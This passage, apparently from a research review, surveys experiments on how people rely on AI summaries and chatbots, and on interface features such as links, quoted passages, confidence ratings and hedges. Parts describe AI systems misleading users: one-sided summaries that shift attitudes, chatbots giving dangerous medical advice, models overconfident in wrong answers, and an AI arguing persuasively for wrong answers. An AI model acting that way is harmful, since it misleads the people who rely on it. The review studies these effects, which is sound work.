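Wang and colleagues connect the larger effect of unfavourable summaries with earlier findings that bad reviews influence shoppers more than good ones. The difference may also arise partly because people who have just read a seller's description already like the product, which leaves their ratings more room to fall than to rise.

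Customer reviews changed ratings about equally whether participants read them before or after the summary, so they could replace an impression the summary had already made. The summary was much less able to replace an impression made by the reviews. When the two disagreed, 46% of attitude ratings stayed the same after participants read the summary, compared with 22.5% after they read the reviews. A first answer therefore doesn't have to determine what someone concludes if they go on to read the original material. But these participants had to read both, whereas people who see an AI Overview on Google usually don't open any of the results below it.

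The experiment tests what people conclude and which source influences them more when the summary and reviews disagree. It only covers shopping, where reviewers have used the product and readers have good reason to trust them over a summary. Readers might not side so readily with the original source if it were a medical paper they found hard to follow. The reworded summaries were also more one-sided than Amazon's usually are. Because the researchers measured the change in ratings right after each source, the results don't show how much of the summary's initial effect remained at the end.

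### Influence that people didn't notice

Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rank the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. Participants ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, and one wrote, "I listen to people over AI." But in about 28% of cases, the summary had changed their ratings more than the reviews had. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognized reliance.

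The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The paper also reports that in 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had influenced them more. Both figures can be right only if nobody ever correctly credited the summary, but the paper's other results show that some people did.

Helpfulness is also different from influence. A shopper might know that a summary put them off the camera and still consider the reviews more helpful, because the reviews explained what was wrong with it. Participants did have some awareness of what had influenced them, since they tended to rank a source higher when it had changed their ratings more. The result is still a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people whether they trust AI answers. Someone can sincerely say they discount AI summaries and still like a product less because of one.

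### One-sided summaries of public issues

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on disputed health topics. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results in random order, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw an AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summary emphasized one side without adding any information that wasn't already in the results.

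Participants' attitudes moved towards the view in the summary they read. On a six-point scale, summaries of the benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than those of people who saw no summary, and summaries of the harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. The same 12 results therefore led to average attitudes almost 0.8 points apart, depending on the summary. These effects are modest. The average person who read about the benefits was more favourable than about 60% of those who saw no summary.

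Xu and colleagues report that the summaries also shifted what people intended to do, such as drinking raw milk, and which policies they supported. These results combine both kinds of summary. When the two kinds were tested separately, only the summaries of harms had a statistically significant effect on intentions and policy support. The difference between the two kinds was not significant, so this is only weak evidence that warnings are more persuasive.

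Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top increased its effect on attitudes by about 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 for harms, but had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. Having a summary mattered more than where it was, so placement seems less important here than in the shopping experiment. This may be partly because Xu and colleagues' participants saw everything on one page and could look at it in any order.

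Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who were less familiar with the topic and on those who trusted AI more. The first result is worrying for editorial control, because people often look up subjects they don't know well. But participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, which may have affected their ratings.

This experiment tests only what people conclude. Participants didn't choose the question and couldn't open any of the results. They answered the survey straight afterwards, so the shift may have faded within a day. Real summaries often mention both sides of a dispute. The study gives good evidence that a summary can influence how people interpret a balanced set of results, but little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

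People may also ignore a summary when they came for the sources. Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, added summaries to a search engine for social scientists and observed 30 users. Participants rarely expanded the summaries. When summaries were available, they clicked on slightly fewer results and reworded their searches slightly less often, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The study tests what people ask and which sources count, and it suggests that a summary replaces less of the reader's own work when it covers a list of papers the reader needs to find anyway.

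### Chatbots and search engines on political facts

Luettgau and colleagues tested whether chatbot users learn more falsehoods than people who search for themselves, as might be expected if chatbots made people accept whatever they read. In their randomised experiment, 1,147 people in Britain researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) using either a chatbot or an internet search engine. Participants rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements before and after the research.

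Researching the topics made people's beliefs more accurate, whether they used a chatbot or search. Agreement with true statements rose by around 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, and agreement with false ones fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Chatbot users spent an average of 18 minutes on the two topics, compared with 20 minutes for those who searched.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots increased political knowledge "to the same extent" as search, which is a little stronger than the data support. They had decided in advance which differences would be too small to matter, but the data are also consistent with larger ones. The gains from chatbots and search could have differed, in either direction, by a third or more of the average gain. The experiment does provide good evidence against a large loss of knowledge.

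In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen view or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed belief in true and false statements. This is reassuring, but some people may still have been persuaded, because shifts towards a claim and shifts away from it could cancel out in the average.

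The results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, because someone can learn the correct figure for net migration from a chatbot and also adopt the opinion in its answer about whether that figure is too high. Luettgau and colleagues also asked about political opinions, and found that researching with a chatbot or a search engine shifted them by similar amounts. But they tested ordinary chatbots, whereas Xu and colleagues wrote summaries that deliberately left out one side. The chatbots in the Luettgau study are now old, and most could not search the web as current ones do. The search engines may also have shown AI summaries.

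In *Generative Echo Chamber*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 people to research a disputed topic, such as student debt relief, and write a short essay. Some used ordinary search and others used a chatbot, but every system drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents. Chatbot users asked more questions that leaned towards their existing view than search users did. In a second experiment with 213 people, this bias grew when the chatbot's answers favoured the user's opinion.

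This study tests what people ask. Its result casts some doubt on the idea that users keep control as long as they choose the questions. A person who freely chooses to ask only why debt relief is a good idea may never hear the case against it. Sharma and colleagues built their own systems with early models, so the result is more useful as a warning than as a measure of current chatbots.

### Cognitive surrender

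Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over one step, such as a multiplication, but keeps thinking about the problem. Their experiments use puzzles with a tempting wrong answer to test which claims people accept.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Without telling participants, the researchers had the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When it gave the wrong answer, people who had consulted it followed it about 80% of the time.

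| Condition | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

These results show how people can become more accurate while giving up control. If a chatbot is right on a share p of puzzles, and people treat its answers as they did here, their expected accuracy is

31.5% + 39.5% × p

People would solve about 67% of the puzzles with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, compared with 46% alone. The chatbot would improve their results as long as it was right on more than about 36% of puzzles. But when they asked for its answer and it was wrong, they would usually accept it.

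A knowledge test like the one Luettgau and colleagues used can't distinguish these users from people who judged each claim for themselves. The difference appears only when the chatbot gets worse or when someone asks about a subject it is less reliable on.

"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of what Shaw and Nave observed. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and participants without a chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right, so many who followed a wrong answer would have made a mistake anyway. If people who had a chatbot but didn't consult it performed like those who had none, then those who consulted it and got a wrong answer were right about 19% of the time. On that rough estimate, the chatbot turned about 27 in every 100 of these answers from right to wrong, far fewer than the 80 that matched its advice. The researchers also couldn't see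 whether someone had thought about an explanation and found it convincing or had simply copied the answer.

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that performs better can be the best choice. The participants' confidence is harder to defend as good judgement. Those with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without one, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not clearly less confident.

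However, when participants in the third experiment rated their confidence on each puzzle separately, every extra ten points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right. People who want to check only some answers could therefore do slightly better by starting with those they feel unsure about.

### How much people learn from a summary

A person might accept a correct answer without understanding it well enough to explain it or adapt it to a new situation. Melumad and Yun (2025) studied this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. Participants learned about a topic from AI summaries or ordinary web links, then wrote advice about it. The experiments mainly test what people conclude or pass on.

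People who learned from AI summaries reported shallower knowledge and felt less invested in the advice they wrote, which was also sparser and less original. According to Melumad and Yun, people risk learning less deeply from summaries, even when the core facts are the same, because they don't find and combine the information themselves. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

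Adding links didn't solve the problem. In an experiment with about 800 people, only about one in four clicked on any of the links that a version of ChatGPT provided, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025), Melumad explains that people who had already read a summary weren't motivated to open the sources. Melumad also considers chatbots fine for quick facts. The traveller who only wants to know whether melatonin works may lose little by reading a summary, but someone who has to advise a relative with several health problems could lose more.

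Short, unoriginal advice can still be correct, and it may show a lack of effort more than a lack of knowledge. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People with more at stake might have asked more questions or opened more links. Participants' reports of how much they learned also have a weakness, since doing more work can make people feel that they learned more.

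An earlier study, described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, found a similar trade-off. People who researched a subject online with ChatGPT reported less mental effort, but those who used a search engine seemed to engage with the subject more deeply.

Research on education has found more favourable results. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that linked the use of language models to moderate or large gains in achievement and knowledge. One found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy and agency. Students usually have exercises and a teacher, and work on a subject for weeks, so they may have to use what a chatbot tells them. Melumad and Yun's participants could read a summary once and stop. The two sets of results are compatible if summaries help people who then have to work with the material, but they don't show whether ordinary users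 do that work.

### Medical decisions with a chatbot

People don't always adopt what a chatbot tells them, even when it would help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache while out with friends. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

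The chatbots were very good at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but much worse when people used them.

| Stage | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Chatbot given the full scenario | 91% to 99% |
| Chatbot during a conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer after using a chatbot | under 34.5% |
| Participant's final answer without an assigned chatbot | at most about 48% |

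The last figure is estimated from the study's odds ratio. People without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, with fewer than half the choices right in each group. Choosing the right course of action may matter more than naming the condition, since a patient who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to have made the diagnosis.

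The experiment tests how users decide what to ask, which claims to accept and what to conclude. Some of the problems came from what users asked. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. In seven of them, users added more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to suggest.

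Participants also lost correct answers when they chose among the chatbot's suggestions. In roughly half or more of the conversations in which a chatbot named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer didn't include one. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions on average, and about 34% of their suggestions were correct. Participants listed 1.3 conditions on average, and about 39% of those were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

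This looks like the opposite of cognitive surrender, and the form of the answers may explain why. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave one answer to each puzzle, which people could copy. The medical chatbots offered several possibilities, and users had to choose among them, often without the knowledge to do so, such as how to tell a migraine from a brain haemorrhage. These users kept more control over their conclusions but did not reach better ones.

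The chatbots also made that choice harder. Two people described the symptoms of a haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Users sometimes coped well with mistakes. One user steered the conversation away from an error, and another held back some information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

Bean and colleagues collected the data in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly. The participants also weren't ill. Real patients can describe symptoms that a written scenario leaves out and have more reason to persist, though they may be too frightened or unwell to do so. But when the researchers had AI systems play the patients and consult the same chatbots, these simulated patients identified a relevant condition 61% of the time. Much of the shortfall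 therefore seems to have come from what people told the chatbots and what they did with the replies, so a more knowledgeable model might not be enough.

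## Trials of interface features meant to improve checking

Besides making the model more knowledgeable, developers can add links to its answers, quote the source, mark doubtful claims or make users wait. A useful feature helps people catch more wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. Many trials measured only trust, so their results don't show whether a feature does this, because trust should rise for right answers and fall for wrong ones.

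Features seem most likely to work when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with a total of 731 people. In these, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task without help, which fits the cost model described earlier.

### Links below the answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test of links. The researchers gave 308 Americans eight factual questions, each with an answer from an invented AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (they don't). The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, and made half of Theta's answers wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both,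 and some with neither.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Links | 32% | 27% |
| Explanation and links | 23% | 20% |

Links made people less likely to accept wrong answers and, if anything, more likely to accept right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both. Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between explanations with and without links. In that comparison, links raised the share of errors people caught from 17% to only 23%.

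If the explanation were removed and the links kept, people would catch more errors but also reject more right answers. At the rates in the table, they would end up with more correct answers overall only if more than about 43% of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Participants opened a link for 26% of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT opened sources at a rate of 64%. The tasks differed, but this supports the suspicion that people are more careful than usual when they are observed.

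When participants opened a link below a wrong answer, they caught the error 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they did not. As in Huang and Hong's experiment, part of the difference may come from more careful people clicking more. Getting people to click is only part of the problem, because participants still accepted 63% of the wrong answers after opening a link, even though Kim and colleagues had found the linked pages to be real, relevant and mostly accurate.

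Some of Theta's wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, the share of South Americans living in Brazil was given as more than two thirds, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People caught 30% of the errors when the explanation contradicted itself, and 17% when it didn't. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find such contradictions and highlight them. Their trial can't show whether highlighting them would also make people reject right answers, because none of Theta's right answers contained a contradiction.

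### Links that lead to the wrong page

Amani and colleagues found that real chatbots' links are less dependable than Theta's. In two trials, researchers gave people bad links to see whether they would notice.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to GPT-4 and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations did not raise trust more than one did.

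Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked when a participant moved the mouse over it, which showed its web address. Participants checked citations in about 10% of the answers that had them. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as people who saw no citations (7.55 compared with 7.73). Seeing the address may have removed the extra trust that an irrelevant citation would otherwise add, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

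Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans text from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, including gun control and vaccines. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. It made no detectable difference whether all the references were valid or one led to a broken or irrelevant page. Participants spent about six seconds longer on each answer with references but showed no sign of noticing the bad ones.

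The two trials had different results on whether people respond to bad references, probably because Li and Aral replaced only one link per answer, while Ding and colleagues made every citation random. Neither trial measured whether people caught wrong answers, and the increases in trust were small. Still, both show that people trust an answer somewhat more when it has links, even before they know where the links lead. Developers would probably help users more by making sure that one link supports the claim than by adding four more links.

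### Quoted passages

A chatbot can also display the relevant part of a source, so that the user doesn't have to search the whole page. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared this with two alternatives in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to check 15 facts that an AI had supposedly taken from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, which is what a link usually leads to. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third saw another AI's explanation of the answer.

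| What people could consult | Time per answer | Judged correctly | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues describe passages as a good compromise because they saved time and the small difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But people with passages also rejected more right answers. If only 10% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, those with passages would judge about 84% of answers correctly, less than the 90% they would get by accepting every answer. In ordinary use, rejecting right answers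 may do less harm, since people who doubt an answer can look further.

The way the software chose passages may explain some of the extra rejections. It looked for paragraphs that shared words with the answer, and participants couldn't open the full article when those paragraphs were not enough. All three groups did about equally well on simple facts, such as a location, but differed on lists and summaries, where the evidence could be spread over the whole article. A quotation therefore seems best suited to a single fact, such as a date or a dose, and should come with a link to the full page.

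The trial probably underestimates the advantage of passages over bare links. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the article, but in ordinary use most people never open one. A passage already visible beside a claim needs no click. Ouyang and Narechania think their students preferred hovering over references because they liked quick previews. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed asked for excerpts so they could see which part of an answer came from the source.

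The AI explanations did badly partly because the researchers told the second AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that it would judge whether each answer was correct. A second AI that was allowed to disagree might catch more errors. Even so, the result suggests that asking a chatbot to defend what it has just said is risky, because it may argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

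Highlighting can also save time. In *HoT* (2025), people took 47 seconds instead of 62 to check answers to arithmetic and reading problems when highlights connected each answer to facts in the question. But *HoT* cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

### What people think "confidence" means

Some developers have considered rating how confident a chatbot is in each answer. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans about such ratings and found that they interpreted them in conflicting ways. If a chatbot marked an answer "85% confident", users could take this to mean that:

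- the answer has an 85% chance of being right
- 85% of the answer is accurate
- 85% of the answer comes from its source
- the chatbot has already checked the answer

Someone who sees a 15% chance of error in a dose has good reason to check it, but someone who thinks the chatbot has already done the checking may not bother. One interviewee said, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several interviewees switched between these readings during the same conversation.

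Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American chatbot users. Each person looked at a screenshot of one answer, which was either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The researchers tested six displays:

- no indicator
- a label saying high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
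- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

People rated the answer's accuracy on a five-point scale. The average was 3.79 with source icons alone and 3.66 with a percentage or a bubble, a difference that could be due to chance. Most interviewees had said they preferred percentages, but answers with percentages received the lowest trust ratings.

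People scored answers with a high confidence rating at 3.77 for accuracy and those with a low one at 3.62. Across the whole experiment, they scored right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. The confidence rating influenced people about as much as the answer's correctness did. Warren and colleagues gave high and low ratings to right and wrong answers alike, so their experiment didn't measure how much a reliable rating would help. But even if the ratings had always been correct, an effect of 0.15 points would probably not have changed many decisions.

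After Warren and colleagues revealed whether the answer was right, the display no longer affected trust or overall impressions. The display's small effect before the reveal is a more serious weakness, since people who already know whether an answer is right no longer need an indicator. The experiment may also have understated the value of the source icons, because participants saw screenshots and could not open the sources.

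Trust fell further after the reveal when the chatbot had expressed high confidence, and most sharply when the answer was wrong. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers prefer cautious confidence ratings. These would protect trust in the chatbot, but they could also lead people to reject right answers.

### Scores for answers, steps and words

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed uncertainty ratings work better. They gave 192 Americans, nearly all with degrees, eight hard medical questions with answers from an AI, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search Google in a panel beside it. One group saw no ratings. The others saw a single uncertainty score, a diagram that scored the arguments for and against the answer, or red shading on words the model had generated with less certainty.

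| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | about 48% | about 17% |
| One score for the answer | about 45% | about 23% |
| Scores for each argument | about 48% | about 18% |
| Shading on uncertain words | about 43% | about 11% |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Shading increased how often they agreed with the AI, from 67% of cases without ratings to 73%, possibly because unshaded words looked safe. The shading was based on the probability the model gave each word as it wrote, and a word can be highly predictable even in a false sentence.

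People who saw the diagram checked less outside the chatbot. They opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people without ratings, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without other sources. That would have been a gain if it had saved time, but people took about as long to answer, with about the same accuracy. They seem to have spent the time on the diagram instead of on outside reading.

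Participants also lost some control over which sources count when they relied on the diagram's scores in place of outside checks. The scores came from the same model that wrote the answer, and models often assign too much confidence to wrong answers. However, participants who used the diagram checked outside sources more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The outside checks they gave up may also have been of little use, because the questions were so hard that searching often failed to settle them. Giving up an outside check would be a much greater loss for a question that a drug label answers in one sentence.

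Other trials of highlighting also suggest that it mostly raises or lowers people's overall trust. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which marking uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. Li and Aral marked claims in orange when web evidence conflicted with them and in green when a valid source supported them. Trust fell by 0.16 points on average, and was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but every version they tested included some orange, so the trial did not measure the effect of green alone.

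### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice. Depending on the design, people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer to appear, or ask to see it.

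According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to avoid the most effective designs.

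Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that such people are more likely to overrely on AI, so forcing may be least effective for the people who most need it.

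*Who Does What?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers tried to counter chatbots' invented claims by making people take steps such as reading first, highlighting text or forming their own view. It cites the same study as evidence that forcing people to take such steps can sometimes make automation bias worse. Perhaps people who have completed a required step feel they have already checked.

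The three original designs don't all suit chatbots. Showing an answer only on request adds nothing, because someone who types a question has already requested an answer. Asking people to answer first can help when they already have an opinion, but many people ask a chatbot because they don't have one yet.

A delay can be used with any question, but the waiting adds up. Suppose a chatbot waits ten seconds before each answer, 2% of its answers are wrong, and the wait helps people catch an extra tenth of those errors. People would then wait about 83 minutes, over 500 answers, for each additional error they caught. That is too long if the error would ruin a cake that took an hour to bake, but worthwhile if it would lead to a dangerous dose. Friction therefore makes most sense for the few answers where an error could do serious harm.

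### A design for a question about a dose

Suppose someone with a new prescription asks a chatbot about the usual dose of labetalol. In Warren and colleagues' correct answer, treatment typically starts at 100 mg twice a day and continues at 200 to 400 mg twice a day, though some patients need a total of 1,200 to 2,400 mg a day. In their wrong answer, treatment starts at 500 mg twice a day. Suppose the chatbot also says what the drug is for and gives advice about missed doses that it found no source for.

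| Claim | What appears beside it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labetalol treats high blood pressure | Nothing | The user already knows this |
| The starting dose is 100 mg twice a day | A sentence from the official drug label, with a link | An error could be dangerous, and one sentence can expose it |
| The usual dose is 200 to 400 mg twice a day | A sentence from the label, with a link | The same |
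| Some patients need up to 2,400 mg a day | A sentence from the label, and a warning that this is a daily total for a doctor to set | The user could mistake it for a single dose |
| Advice about a missed dose | A warning that the chatbot found no source, and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist | There is nothing to quote |

If the chatbot wrongly wrote 500 mg, the user would see 100 mg in the label quotation beside it. Noticing the difference takes no medical knowledge and hardly any time. This works only if the system searches for the label's starting dose independently of the chatbot's answer. A system that searched for "500 mg" might find a sentence about a daily total and appear to confirm the error. The page's date and country should appear with the quotation so that the user can spot an outdated or foreign source.

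The chatbot could add a little friction by prompting the user to type in the dose printed on the box before it answers. This way of having the user answer first suits someone with a prescription, who has a reliable figure to compare with the chatbot's. The design combines features that researchers have mostly tested separately, and Irons and colleagues say combinations still need study.

A warning that appears on every claim can't help readers tell which claims are right. Both of Warren and colleagues' answers about labetalol, one right and one wrong, end with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional.

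Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, five of them wrong, and each claim takes three minutes to check. If every claim has a warning, the user can't use the warnings to decide where to start, and checking them all takes five hours. If only ten claims have warnings and four of those are wrong, the user can catch four of the five errors in half an hour.

People may also stop paying attention. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians as one way that forcing can backfire. Li and Aral's participants spent about five seconds less on each answer when it contained highlighting, and even less when all of it was orange. The warnings didn't make participants read more closely, although they had little to check because those answers had no links.

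Selective warnings carry their own risk, because users may assume that unmarked claims are safe. If the chatbot in the example placed its ten warnings per 100 claims at random, they would mark, on average, only one error in every 200 claims, and users would have a false reason to trust the rest. Developers therefore need to test how often unmarked claims are wrong before relying on the warnings.

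## How chatbots word their answers and what developers ask of them

Developers can also put a warning in the answer itself by training the model to write "I'm not sure" beside a doubtful claim. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should behave, including how to handle doubt, disagreement and the user's judgement. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026.

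### What the two companies ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic give their models similar instructions about uncertainty. OpenAI asks its models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than the evidence supports. Anthropic also objects to "epistemic cowardice", or staying vague to avoid controversy, so Claude can't satisfy the constitution by hedging everything.

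Neither company is as specific about sources. In its 2025 version, OpenAI asked for credible sources where appropriate, and Anthropic tells Claude that, when helping a journalist, it should find sources and check facts as an exemplary journalist would. The model therefore has to decide whether a traveller's question about melatonin needs a link. Some products are instead built to cite sources. In November 2026 OpenAI offered developers healthcare versions of its models that can search an index of medical evidence and return cited findings, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

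OpenAI wants its models to be objective by default on disputed subjects. A user can ask for one side of an argument, but the model should not assume they want only one side because it might please them. This could help users like those in Sharma and colleagues' study, who tended to ask chatbots questions that leaned towards their existing views. But it isn't obvious whether "Why is debt relief a good idea?" is a request for one side or a question from someone who hasn't thought of the other. Anthropic asks Claude to present balanced perspectives instead of advocating, an approach Lawfare describes as reticence. In its published guidelines for the Gemini app, Google also favours a balanced account unless the user requests a particular view.

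OpenAI and Anthropic both want users to make their own decisions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about someone about to send an angry email. The model can point out that they might regret it, but should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually want as a decision they have already made. Anthropic asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning.

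Both companies accept some kinds of reliance. OpenAI wants its models to do work that people can rely on. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for working code without wanting to learn programming. It compares healthy trust in AI with trust in a doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it were not. The second condition is hard to meet. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who happened to get more wrong answers from a chatbot were not clearly less confident.

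The documents differ more in how they guide the model. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in an earlier version of the spec, and objectivity as a stronger "user-level" rule. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), context alone can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule. A few curt messages might therefore have been enough to make the model stop expressing uncertainty, but not to make it take sides.

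Compared with OpenAI, Anthropic depends more on Claude's character and judgement. Mowshowitz thinks this difference has grown, and complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model how to handle difficult cases. Deciding how much doubt to express is often difficult.

### When a hedge is worth including

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, followed by no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. A hedge therefore has a cost when the answer is right and a benefit when it is wrong. If q is the chance of error, h is the average cost of hedging a right answer, and d is the average harm that hedging a wrong answer prevents, the chatbot should hedge when

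q × d > (1 − q) × h, or q > h ÷ (h + d)

Suppose a hedge makes people spend an average of one minute on needless checking when the answer is right, and saves them 20 minutes when it is wrong. The chatbot should then hedge if the chance of error is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the answer is about a child's medicine and the hedge prevents harm as bad as losing 2,000 minutes, the chatbot should hedge if the chance of error is above about 1 in 2,000.

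By this rule, a chatbot would hedge almost every answer about a dose. But the rule treats each answer separately, while readers may pay less attention to a hedge after seeing it 50 times. As d falls, the case for hedging weakens, even though the subject is just as dangerous. For doses, quoting the drug label may therefore help readers more than another hedge.

### Experiments on hedges and length

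In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers. People seemed to do better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. This is some reason to prefer first-person hedges, but it doesn't establish that the two kinds work differently.

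Most answers don't come with such clear hedges. Steyvers and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read their explanations. They measured each with expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

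Expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

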